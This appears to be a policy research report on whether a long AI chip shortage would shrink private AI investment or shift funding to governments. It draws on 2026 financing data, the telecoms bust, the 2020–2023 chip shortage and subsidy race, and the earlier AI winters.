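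## Would a long chip shortage deflate private investment or shift the funding to states?

Racing is expensive, and private investors and lenders pay for much of it. Their demand for growth is one of the main incentives to race. A long chip shortage could weaken that incentive by causing losses that drive investors and lenders away. Governments might then take over the funding for their own reasons.

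### What AI investment rests on

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI, according to company guidance totaled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four used to cover their capital spending easily from earnings, but over the 12 months to September their free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) fell 70% from a year earlier, to $62 billion. It was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The rating agency S&P expects six of the largest spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

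Cloud companies have to raise money for any capital spending that their operating cash doesn't cover. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, which is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects the cloud companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027 and borrow more than $400 billion of it (Wallstreetcn, *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱*, 2026).

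Bonds are a small part of what these companies have promised to pay. The Bank of England's estimate of their total exposure, just over $4 trillion, also includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments and $130 billion of leases that have not started yet, according to its quarterly filing (discussed in Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

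Some of the money is circular, with suppliers funding or guaranteeing their own customers. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which has promised to spend far more on Amazon's cloud services. Nvidia has backed companies that buy its chips. Alphabet has guaranteed $98.5 billion of payments for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and its order book includes a $16.8 billion contract with a joint venture it partly owns. In a chip shortage, a supplier like this could lose sales and have to honour its guarantees at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one market is now more likely to spread to others.

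All this depends on revenue continuing to grow fast. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it. Even that may not be enough. The research firm Gartner estimates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, but expects AI to bring in at most $3.6 trillion (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*).

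Anthropic is an extreme case. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute and has $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

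### Who gains and who loses from a delay

A shortage would make chips already running more valuable, because customers would have to compete for them. The chips' owners would also spend less, since there would be few new chips to buy. A rich cloud company could therefore end the first year of a shortage with more cash than it had planned.

Microsoft experienced a very mild version of this in the third quarter of 2026. It spent about $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. Its free cash flow was $18.6 billion, its cloud business Azure grew by 48%, and investors were pleased. Alphabet's shares, by contrast, fell by more than 12% after its results. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet also had disappointing advertising revenue and a large fine to pay. Still, investors did not seem to mind Microsoft's unplanned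 delay.

Investors would probably mind a two-year delay. If Amazon's cloud business got no new chips in 2027 and 2028, it would need to earn almost twice as much from each existing chip to meet its growth target. Higher prices and better software would help. Meta, for example, expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But a company with no chips in its data centre would have nothing to charge for, and its debts would still fall due.

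A simple example shows how much damage a two-year delay could do. It makes these assumptions:

- A company builds a $10 billion data centre. Buildings and power cost $3.5 billion and chips and networking $6.5 billion, the same split as in Alphabet's recent spending.
- The owners put in $2 billion, which the company spends first, and borrow the other $8 billion at 7% a year. Top-rated data centre bonds yielded nearly that much in November 2026, up from under 5% in January, according to Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*.
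- Once the chips are running, customers pay $2.5 billion a year for five years, after electricity and other running costs.
- The company repays the loan in five equal instalments, the first of them a year after the planned delivery date.
- The price of the chips doesn't change, and the data centre has no resale value.

If the chips arrive on time, each instalment is $1.95 billion and the owners keep $0.55 billion a year. If they arrive two years late and the lender insists on the original schedule, the owners must pay $3.9 billion before earning anything, nearly twice what they put in at the start. Most would default. The lender could instead add the unpaid interest to the debt and have the five instalments start a year after the chips arrive. The result, shown in the table, depends heavily on whether the company had already paid for the chips.

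| | Chips on time | Two years late, prepaid | Two years late, payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt when the chips arrive | $8.00bn | $9.16bn | $8.22bn |
| Annual instalment | $1.95bn | $2.23bn | $2.00bn |
| Left for the owners each year | $0.55bn | $0.27bn | $0.50bn |
| Fall in rent that would leave the instalments uncovered | 22% | 11% | 20% |

A lender willing to wait gets its money back in every column, as long as rents don't fall. The owners who prepaid get back only $1.3 billion of their $2 billion. To earn the annual return they originally expected, they would need rents about 17% higher than planned.

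Rents would be higher during the shortage, but this company would have no chips to rent out then. Its chips would arrive when everybody else's did, and rents would probably be falling by then. A fixed-price contract would protect the company only if the customer couldn't cancel it because of the delay.

A long shortage would hurt chip rental companies, property developers and their lenders more than it would hurt the richest AI developers. Much of what the AI developers have promised to pay is for chips and capacity that don't exist yet, and they presumably wouldn't have to pay if nobody could deliver them.

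### Is money replacing chips as the limit?

Lenders were already nervous by October 2026, without any supply shock. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described their fear and exasperation as growing noticeably. The clearest case is CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out. It had $104 billion of orders still to fulfil, yet in mid-October its bonds yielded more than 15%, and the cost of insuring them implied a more than 50% chance of default within five years. By late November some of its notes sold for 74 cents on the dollar and yielded about 18%.

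The trouble also reached much larger companies. Ma reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, that S&P lowered its credit outlook for Meta, and that a large European bank was close to the most it could lend to the technology sector. Worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. (A Goldman Sachs trader quoted by Wallstreetcn described September's bond sales by cloud and chip companies as huge, so the size of the fall may depend on what counts as AI debt.)

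Costs were rising too. Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue grew by 26% and its costs by 68%, although nearly $10 billion of those costs came from lawsuits.

Chip rents then began to fall. SpaceX's cut in Blackwell rents only brought smaller customers down to about what its biggest customers already paid. The chips Anthropic gave up were about 50,000 older H200s. An index of H200 rental deals fell 16% from early November, more than enough to make the prepaid loan in the example fail. Parekh also cites a JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, which helps explain the talk of a glut. But the rent for another Nvidia chip, the B200, was still 48% higher than in late August, so the fall looks more like the end of a spike than a collapse in demand.

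Money seems to be becoming the tighter limit for weaker companies. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in October that capital was the industry's biggest constraint. CoreWeave has plenty of customers, so its problem is hard to explain otherwise. Strong companies can still raise large sums. Within a few days around the start of November, Microsoft borrowed $25 billion and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between companies with cash and those that depend on capital markets.

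A supply shock in these conditions would at first make financing easier. Companies would have fewer chips to pay for, fears of a glut would disappear, and even CoreWeave would earn more from the chips it already has. Jingyue Hsiao (2026) argues in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could similarly ease the financial pressure on AI developers. Easier financing would help preserve the race, because developers that might otherwise have run out of money would still be in it when chips returned.

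Fear of running out of money can also make companies hurry. Meta said in a filing that it wanted to raise funds "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". Investors have also bought shares on the promise of rapid progress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that recursive self-improvement is central to its business and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who accepted that argument would want Anthropic to resume at full speed after a shortage. For that to change, investors would have to stop believing that AI progress will pay off, and a chip shortage would give them little reason to, because they could easily blame the shortage for slow progress.

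### What happened after the telecoms bust

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid far more optical fibre than they needed. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers lent money to their own customers, much as AI suppliers do now. One of these equipment makers, Lucent, had promised about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000.

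When the new networks failed to earn enough to repay their debts, investors stopped lending. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Capital spending by American telecoms companies roughly halved in three years.

The networks kept running throughout. WorldCom left bankruptcy under the name MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, which Singapore's government controls, bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million. New owners like these had paid so little for the fibre that they could sell capacity cheaply and still make a profit, which helped online video and cloud computing grow.

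The telecom bust changed the race for some years. Companies no longer laid fibre just because a rival was doing so, and lenders demanded evidence of customers before they would lend. But demand for internet capacity kept growing, and investment eventually recovered. If AI followed the same path, a financial collapse would slow the race and change who owned the companies in it, but would not end it.

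An AI bust could be worse than the telecoms bust, but the recovery could also be faster. Parekh puts AI investment at 3.6% of American GDP, against a peak of 1.1% for the telecoms and internet boom, so the losses could be much larger. Fibre also lasts for decades, while Alphabet assumes that its servers last six years, although servers would stay in use for longer in a chip shortage. But unlike most of the telecoms companies that failed, the companies that spend most on AI have large, profitable businesses in advertising, software or retail. They could buy bankrupt rivals' data centres and continue.

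### When would states step in?

Governments would probably start by rescuing chip factories. The United States did this in August 2025 with Intel, which was losing money trying to make chips for other companies. The government took a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants already promised under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support domestic chipmaking. Private investment in AI was booming at the time, so governments will sometimes buy into companies they consider strategic even when private investment hasn't collapsed.

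China has done the same on a larger scale and for longer. Its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, began investing in Chinese chipmakers in 2014. A third round in May 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

Wealthy Persian Gulf states invest directly in AI developers. MGX, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. During a shortage, these states could buy unfinished data centres cheaply, much as a company controlled by Singapore's government bought Global Crossing. They might have less to spend if the shortage came from a war that also stopped their oil and gas exports.

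Governments would be less willing to rescue an ordinary rental company or its shareholders. They might still do so indirectly if bad AI loans threatened the banks, or if a foreign rival offered to buy the data centres. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company, had planned to buy Global Crossing with the Singaporean company, but withdrew in 2003 after American officials raised security concerns.

Public money could hardly replace private spending at its present level. The four largest technology companies plan to spend more in five days of 2026 than the US government paid for its stake in Intel, and the third round of China's Big Fund would cover about three and a half weeks of their spending. If the US government took over all of that spending, its deficit of almost $2 trillion would grow by more than a third. The Bank of England also warns that rising public debt has left governments less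 able to respond to shocks. If private funding collapsed, a state could more easily keep one or two developers and a few factories going. Development would then be slower overall, but the race would be more openly between countries.

### Would public money be less hurried?

A government can wait longer than a lender. The third round of the Big Fund runs for 15 years, whereas the loan in the example is due in five. A state-funded developer also wouldn't need an impressive new model every few months to attract its next investor. Public funders can still lose patience, as British and American agencies did with AI research in the 1970s.

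The stronger reason to expect public money to be more tied to rivalry than private money is that governments invest for different returns. A private investor gives up when a company seems unlikely to make a profit, but a government that wants to stay ahead of its rival may see losses as a cost of security and keep paying. In 2022, Chinese investigators detained several senior Big Fund officials on suspicion of corruption. Private investors would probably have asked for their money back after a similar scandal, but two years later the government approved the fund's largest round so far.

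How much public funding speeds up development depends on what the government wants from it. Singapore bought Global Crossing as a commercial bargain. The Gulf funds want profits and influence, and because they own shares in several rival developers, they have less reason than a national government to care which one wins. But a government that thought AI would decide its contest with a rival would remove the limit that investors' doubts place on spending, and would probably also classify the research.

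In a chip shortage, most governments would also spend money on building chip factories to end it. This would do little to speed up AI for several years, but when the shortage ended, more chips would arrive than private companies alone would have paid for.

Public money could come with conditions that private lenders have no reason to impose, such as safety tests or a limit on the speed of development, but the Intel deal included no such conditions. The US government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its main protection was a right to buy another 5% of the company cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories.

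## Did the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 intensify national rivalry over technology?

The last big supply shock in chips ran from 2020 to 2023, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. During it and soon after, the US, the European Union, Japan and China all put large sums into chipmaking, and the US cut China off from the best chips. The timing of these decisions and where the money went only partly support the view that the shortage made governments compete harder.

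### Cheap chips and idle car plants

In early 2020, carmakers and other manufacturers expected a long slump and cut their chip orders. When sales recovered in the second half of the year, chipmakers could not raise output fast enough, as Caixin Global's *How a perfect storm created a global chip shortage* (2021) recounts. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* adds factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and pandemic closures to the causes. By May 2021, buyers were waiting 18 weeks for an order, four weeks longer than at the previous peak.

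Rivalry between the US and China also helped cause the shortage. In May 2020 the US moved to stop Huawei from having chips made abroad with American technology, and Huawei began stockpiling. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Huawei sanctions snarled chip supply chains* (2021) said Huawei took most of the available components to keep its phone business running for another year. Other phone makers then rushed to book capacity, and carmakers found none left when their sales recovered. After the US also blacklisted SMIC, some buyers were afraid to use any Chinese chip factory, according to an executive quoted in Inquirer's *Trump's China tech war backfires on automakers as chips run short*. Bown (2021) counts the shift in American trade policy that began in 2018 among the biggest causes of the shortage.

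The scarcest chips were mostly cheap ones made with older processes. Chipmakers label their manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes, and in 2020 the newest was 5. The Commerce Department found the worst mismatches between supply and demand in simple control chips made at 40 to 250 nanometres, and in analog chips and light sensors made with processes of similar age. Cars, appliances and medical devices depend on these chips, and a car plant that lacks one of them can't finish its cars. The typical buyer's stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021.

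Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected and, by some analysts' estimates, lost more than $210 billion in revenue, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*. The same statement attributes a third of that year's American inflation to car prices. German car production fell to its 1975 level, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025).

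### The measures in order

| Date | Measure | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The US puts Huawei and 114 affiliates on its trade blacklist | None |
| May 2020 | The US restricts Huawei's use of foreign chip factories | None |
| June 2020 | Senators introduce two chip bills | About $23 billion plus tax credits in one, $25 billion in the other |
| January 2021 | A defence act authorises chip subsidies | None yet |
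| June 2021 | The Senate passes the US Innovation and Competition Act | $52 billion for chips, in a package of about $250 billion |
| February 2022 | The European Commission proposes its Chips Act, in force from September 2023 | At least €43 billion, mostly from member states |
| August 2022 | The CHIPS and Science Act becomes law in the US | $39 billion for factories, $11 billion for research, and a 25% tax credit |
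| August 2022 | Eight Japanese companies found the chipmaker Rapidus | ¥70 billion at first, about ¥1.7 trillion pledged by 2025 |
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | None |
| July 2023 | China announces export licences for gallium and germanium | None |
| May 2024 | China raises the third round of its Big Fund | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion |

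The first four measures came before nearly all of the damage. Inquirer cites an estimate that the shortage had reduced global vehicle production by only 202,000 by mid-January 2021.

China's chip industry gained from the shortage as well as from state money. Chinese chip companies' sales rose 18% in 2021 to more than 1 trillion yuan. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Sanctions Help China Supercharge Its Chipmaking Industry* explains that foreign buyers who could not get chips elsewhere turned to Chinese suppliers, sometimes paying a premium.

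### Most of the money went to other chips

The US spent its subsidies mainly on the most advanced chips. Of the $30.7 billion that the Commerce Department had awarded by January 2025, about 59% was for leading-edge logic chips and 20% for leading-edge memory, or roughly $24 billion in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Current-generation and older chips together got 10%, or roughly $3 billion, and some of that was for kinds of chip that had never run short. Congress had reserved only $2 billion of the $39 billion for older chips.

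These shares overstate the mismatch a little, because an advanced factory costs far more than one for older chips. The US also had good reason to want advanced factories, since in 2022 it made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale. The Commerce Department expected its awards to raise the American share of world output of these chips to 20% by 2030. But advanced factories addressed dependence on Taiwan and South Korea, a different problem from the shortage that had stopped the car plants.

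Europe made a similar choice in its Chips Act, which adopted an existing target of producing 20% of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030. Cutting-edge meant below 5 nanometres, but in 2020 no European factory could make chips below 22 nanometres. European companies surveyed in 2022 expected to need mostly chips of 65 to 90 nanometres, and the auditors point out that cutting-edge chips were not the main supply problem during the pandemic.

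Rapidus intends to make 2-nanometre chips from 2027, which would not help a carmaker short of control chips. But Japan also subsidised a TSMC factory in Kumamoto, finished in 2024, that makes older types of chip for Japanese car and sensor companies. Of all these projects, it comes closest to addressing the shortage itself.

### Did the shortage cause the rivalry?

American politicians wanted to support domestic chip production before the shortage, as bills from June 2020 show. *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors* (2020), a press release from Senator Mark Warner's office, argues from national security, jobs and Chinese ambitions. *Cotton Bill to Support Semiconductor Manufacturing in U.S* (2020), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, warns of the Chinese Communist Party's "dangerous leverage". Neither mentions a shortage. The Senate adopted a version of Warner's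 bill that July, and Breaking Defense's *Should US pay semiconductor makers to compete vs China* (2020) attributed its support in both parties to fear of dependence on foreign factories, especially Chinese ones.

A year later, the same politicians were defending the policy with a new argument. When the Senate voted in June 2021, Warner reused a sentence from his 2020 statement about how much of the economy depends on chips, but changed the examples. In 2020 they were self-driving cars, supercomputers and augmented reality. In *Warner Applauds Senate Passage of Legislation to Invest in American Innovation* (2021), they were planes, cars and household appliances. He then immediately turned to China, which he said had out-invested the US.

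Others linked the funding to the shortage more directly. Bangor Daily News' *Senate approves expansive bill to boost US competitiveness with China* (2021) described the $52 billion as a remedy for it. In January 2022, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo cited lost car production and rising car prices when urging Congress to approve the money. Yet she had said earlier, when the Senate voted, that the funding "isn't just about addressing the current semiconductor chip shortage" (the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina M. Raimondo Applauds Senate Bipartisan Passage*). In *The Senate is looking to pass legislation that would help the U.S*, Freking (2021) presents competition with China as what united the two parties, and the shortage as exposing a weakness.

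The shortage probably helped persuade Congress to fund its chip subsidies. Congress had authorised them in January 2021 without providing the money, and many authorised programmes never get their full funding. Five months later, with car plants idle, 68 senators voted for $52 billion. It is impossible to know how many would have done so without the shortage. It is also easy to exaggerate how much the shortage raised Congress's ambitions, since Warner's first bill offered a 40% tax credit and Congress eventually passed 25%. Congress still moved slowly, and the final law came fourteen months after the Senate's vote.

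Export controls were less connected to the shortage than the subsidies were, but they did more to sharpen the rivalry. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies (Arnold & Porter, 2022). Before that, the US had aimed only to stay a couple of generations ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the October rules by citing China's use of advanced chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. It mentions supply concerns only as the reason for a temporary licence that let companies keep making certain items in China for use elsewhere.

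One thing connects the shortage to US controls on Chinese chipmaking. In February 2021, with chips in short supply, President Biden ordered a review of weak points in American supply chains, including chips. According to Baker McKenzie, the review recommended controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to protect the American lead. But the US had been restricting Huawei for two years by then and would very likely have extended its controls anyway.

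The case for a direct effect is stronger in Europe. The European Court of Auditors calls the Chips Act the EU's response to the shortage, and the European Commission skipped the usual impact assessment and public consultation to save time. But the Commission had already been trying since 2013 to stop the decline in Europe's share of chip production.

The shortage did not cause the rivalry. It raised car prices, which gave people who already wanted an industrial contest with China an argument that voters would notice, and it probably made the subsidies larger and brought them forward. The US would probably have imposed the October 2022 export controls in much the same form without the shortage.

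### Cooperation inside a bloc

Supply shocks have also brought governments together. In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the US and several other countries that supported Israel, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Importing countries first competed for the remaining oil, and some sought private deals with the producers. But in November 1974, a US-led group of them founded the International Energy Agency. Its members agreed to keep emergency stocks, cut consumption together, and share oil if supplies to the group or any one member fell by 7% or more. They first released stocks together in 1991, during the Gulf War.

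The agency was a lasting institution created in response to a shock that none of its members had chosen, which is roughly what supporters of the reset view hope for. But its members were already allies or close partners. It was meant to weaken the producers' hold over them, and it did nothing to moderate the contest between the US and the Soviet Union. France stayed out until 1992 because it disliked the confrontation with the producers.

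During the chip shortage, the US also cooperated with allies and partner governments, and some of this cooperation was aimed at China. Warner's 2020 bill included $750 million for a fund with allies, partly to align their policies towards "non-market economies". In 2021 the US set up an early alert system for pandemic closures at chip factories around the world and worked with partner governments to keep plants open safely. In December 2022 the US and the EU agreed to warn each other of disruptions and to share information about their subsidies so that they would not outbid each other. By April 2024 they were also voicing joint concern about unfair practices in the market for older chips, a complaint aimed mainly at China.

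Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on the AI supply chain, is the newest arrangement of this kind. It had 14 signatories by April 2026, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, India and Qatar, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Taiwan has not signed but endorsed it in a joint statement with the US in January, and China is not a member. Pax Silica is only modest evidence that shocks produce cooperation, because its members were preparing for a disruption as much as reacting to one. It also can't replace supplies that stop, as Qatar's helium did during the war in Iran.

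Allies cooperate more easily after a shock because they share the losses and expect to help each other again. A country may suspect its rival of causing the shortage, or the rival may stand to gain from it. Nothing in the record of 2020 to 2023 resembles an agreement between the US and China to share scarce chips or limit their competition.

### The programmes in 2026

Governments kept spending after the shortage ended, though not always on chips. By April 2026 the US had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the grants it had awarded, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). New recipients include a rare-earth mining company, a magnet maker and a metal refinery. The Commerce Department has begun taking shares in companies in exchange for grants, most prominently in Intel, and has cancelled $7.8 billion of awards from the $11 billion research programme. In 2025 Congress raised the tax credit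 from 25% to 35%, but only for factories that begin construction before the end of 2026.

Demand for AI now affects chip factory construction schedules as much as subsidies do. TSMC has brought forward its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027 because of AI orders. Intel, which has struggled to find customers, has put off its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030.

Europe will probably miss its target by a wide margin. The Commission itself forecasts that the EU's share will rise from 9.8% in 2022, the figure given by EUbusiness, to 11.7% in 2030. The system meant to anticipate the next shortage was still in its very early stages in 2025.

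Shortages of older chips may be more likely than before. In *The Endless Chip War* (2026), the chip researcher Rakesh Kumar predicts that TSMC and Samsung will stop making them within two to three years, because advanced chips earn more and cheap Chinese competition is squeezing profits on older ones. Several American makers of older or specialised chips were still waiting for final awards in June 2026, including Microchip Technology, which makes the kind of control chip that carmakers lacked in 2021.

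### From car chips to AI chips

A shortage of AI chips would affect the technology that the US and China are competing over. In 2021, governments could subsidise advanced chips in the name of security while the shortage was in other chips. In an AI chip shortage, a factory that made AI chips would both relieve the shortage and strengthen a country against its rival, so even a government that cared only about supply would appear to be racing.

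The shortage also does not test whether a pause in visible AI progress would lower expectations, because there was no such pause. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. The car industry bore much of the loss, and carmakers were not racing to build AI.

Subsidies passed during an AI chip shock would probably come too late to shorten it, as they did in the chip shortage. A chip factory takes two to five years to become operational, and the Commerce Department made its first final award in September 2024, after the shortage had ended. The subsidies would also create companies and regions with an interest in continued support, as the larger tax credit of 2025 suggests.

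Governments in a hurry also tend to use plans they already have. When the shortage began, American senators had subsidy bills ready, and nobody had a worked-out plan for restraining the contest with China. By late 2026 there are proposals for pacing, as well as the White House Accord, but the policies that favour competition are much further along. The US has an office that hands out chip subsidies and a bureau that enforces export controls, which it tightened again in November. Both could expand within weeks of a shock.

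## What do past AI winters show about expectations and research culture?

AI research continued through the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023, but it had suffered two real setbacks earlier, known as AI winters, one in the mid-1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. In both, funders cut their spending because they stopped believing that AI would deliver what researchers had promised, not because they wanted to make AI safer. The winters are the reset view's best evidence from AI's history, because they changed the field's expectations, its methods and some of its leaders.

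### The first winter

The trouble started with machine translation, which American defence, intelligence and science agencies had funded for about a decade, mainly to read Russian documents. In 1964 they set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to judge the results. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee's report of November 1966 concluded that machines would not give the government better or cheaper translations. Translations from the Air Force's system took 109 days, including human editing, while outside contractors took at least 65. There was no shortage of translators either. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month.

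The committee estimated that the government had spent $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks American translation research received closer to $12–13 million. The report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and researchers long kept quiet about their interest in the subject. Hutchins warns against exaggerating its impact, though, since some projects had already lost their funding and others continued into the 1970s. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, thought the cuts were timely because the existing programmes had already done most of what was then possible.

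Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI as a whole. He supported research on automation and on computer models of the brain, but saw little value in attempts to link the two by building robots. In his survey, published with replies from researchers in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), he blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as a problem gets larger. If a program has ten choices at every step, a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead, so more computing power would not rescue the methods of the time.

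Lighthill's survey was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer. The council was worried about cost because researchers in Edinburgh and Sussex wanted money for expensive American computers. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the survey. The next major British effort began only after a review in September 1982.

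### How severe was it?

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that AI as a whole kept growing in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. That is about 23% a year, slightly faster than in the four years before the Lighthill report. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson also remembers roughly 1975 to 1985 as a boom, and writes in *Boomtimes* (2013) that the promise of important applications sustained overall funding from government and industry.

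But membership figures measure interest rather than funding. Until the early 1970s, most of the AI funding from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went to MIT and Stanford, and Haigh accepts that such elite laboratories felt any cuts most. *AI evolution*, in Technology's Stories, says ARPA began cutting AI funding at the start of the 1970s because the promised thinking machines had not appeared. The evidence for a winter is therefore strong for machine translation and British AI, but much weaker for American AI as a whole.

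In 1973, Haigh writes, Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose because it worried about the military's power over universities during the Vietnam era. Of everything in the two winters, this most resembles a supply shock, since researchers lost funding for reasons unrelated to their results. The field kept growing and found other sponsors. This partly supports the resumption view, although the law's effect is hard to separate from the effect of ARPA's own disappointment with AI.

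### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The most famous was XCON, which worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year (Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM). Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

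Expert systems disappointed most customers. They gave unreliable answers to questions their rules barely covered, couldn't learn, and needed constant revision. Companies that had bought them to replace scarce experts had to hire other experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, which few other companies could afford.

Many expert systems ran on workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Perhaps 7,000 of these machines existed by 1988, but the market for them had begun to collapse around 1987 because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could do the same work for much less money. AI lost its specialised hardware because computing power had become cheap and plentiful, the opposite of what happens in a chip shortage.

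*Between the Booms*, Haigh's next article in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. In South Korea, though, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### The race with Japan

Governments had helped to create the boom by racing each other. In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would work in parallel and reason using logic. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor known as the father of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the US in computing unless the US government invested massively in the technology. He had a stake in this, as he co-founded three companies in the field. Haigh writes that his campaign was very successful. In 1983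 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost $1 billion over ten years. Britain and the European Community also started programmes.

The race favoured applications over basic research. In 1984, American AI researchers complained that $21 million for basic research had disappeared from DARPA's budget, apparently because officials thought AI was ready for use.

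Strategic Computing rested on the assumption that existing AI methods would work on a large scale once computers were fast enough. Computers did get faster, and speech recognition made good progress, but other projects disappointed. At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle. DARPA's leaders then quietly abandoned the programme's AI goals and turned to high-performance numerical computing. Japan's project failed commercially.

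The two governments' disappointment with their own results explains this better than exhaustion does. Budget cuts under President Reagan played a part, but both governments could have afforded to continue. The US did not wait for its rival to fail before stopping, since Japan's project still had more than four years to run when DARPA gave up the vehicle. American officials may already have had doubts about the Japanese project, which would have made the decision easier. The two countries did not need a treaty or inspectors to end their race, because each had lost interest in winning it.

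Governments had found that hand-written rules and logic would not win the prize soon. This did not show that there was no prize, but many people concluded that AI itself was a failure. Some of the work DARPA had paid for became useful later, including research at Carnegie Mellon University on self-driving vehicles. The race stopped because governments believed the prize was out of reach, and it could start again once they changed their minds.

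### What changed in research

Many researchers stopped using the name "artificial intelligence". Senator recalls that they wrote funding proposals about "machine intelligence" or "decision support" instead, and in the 1990s companies sold much the same rule-based software as "business logic". Some had changed labels earlier. According to Bushell, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an Edinburgh researcher who sided with Lighthill, coined "cognitive science" for the use of computers to study the mind. The Yale professor Drew McDermott had predicted the renaming in 1984, when he described a worst case in which the boom collapsed and nobody could get money for AI.

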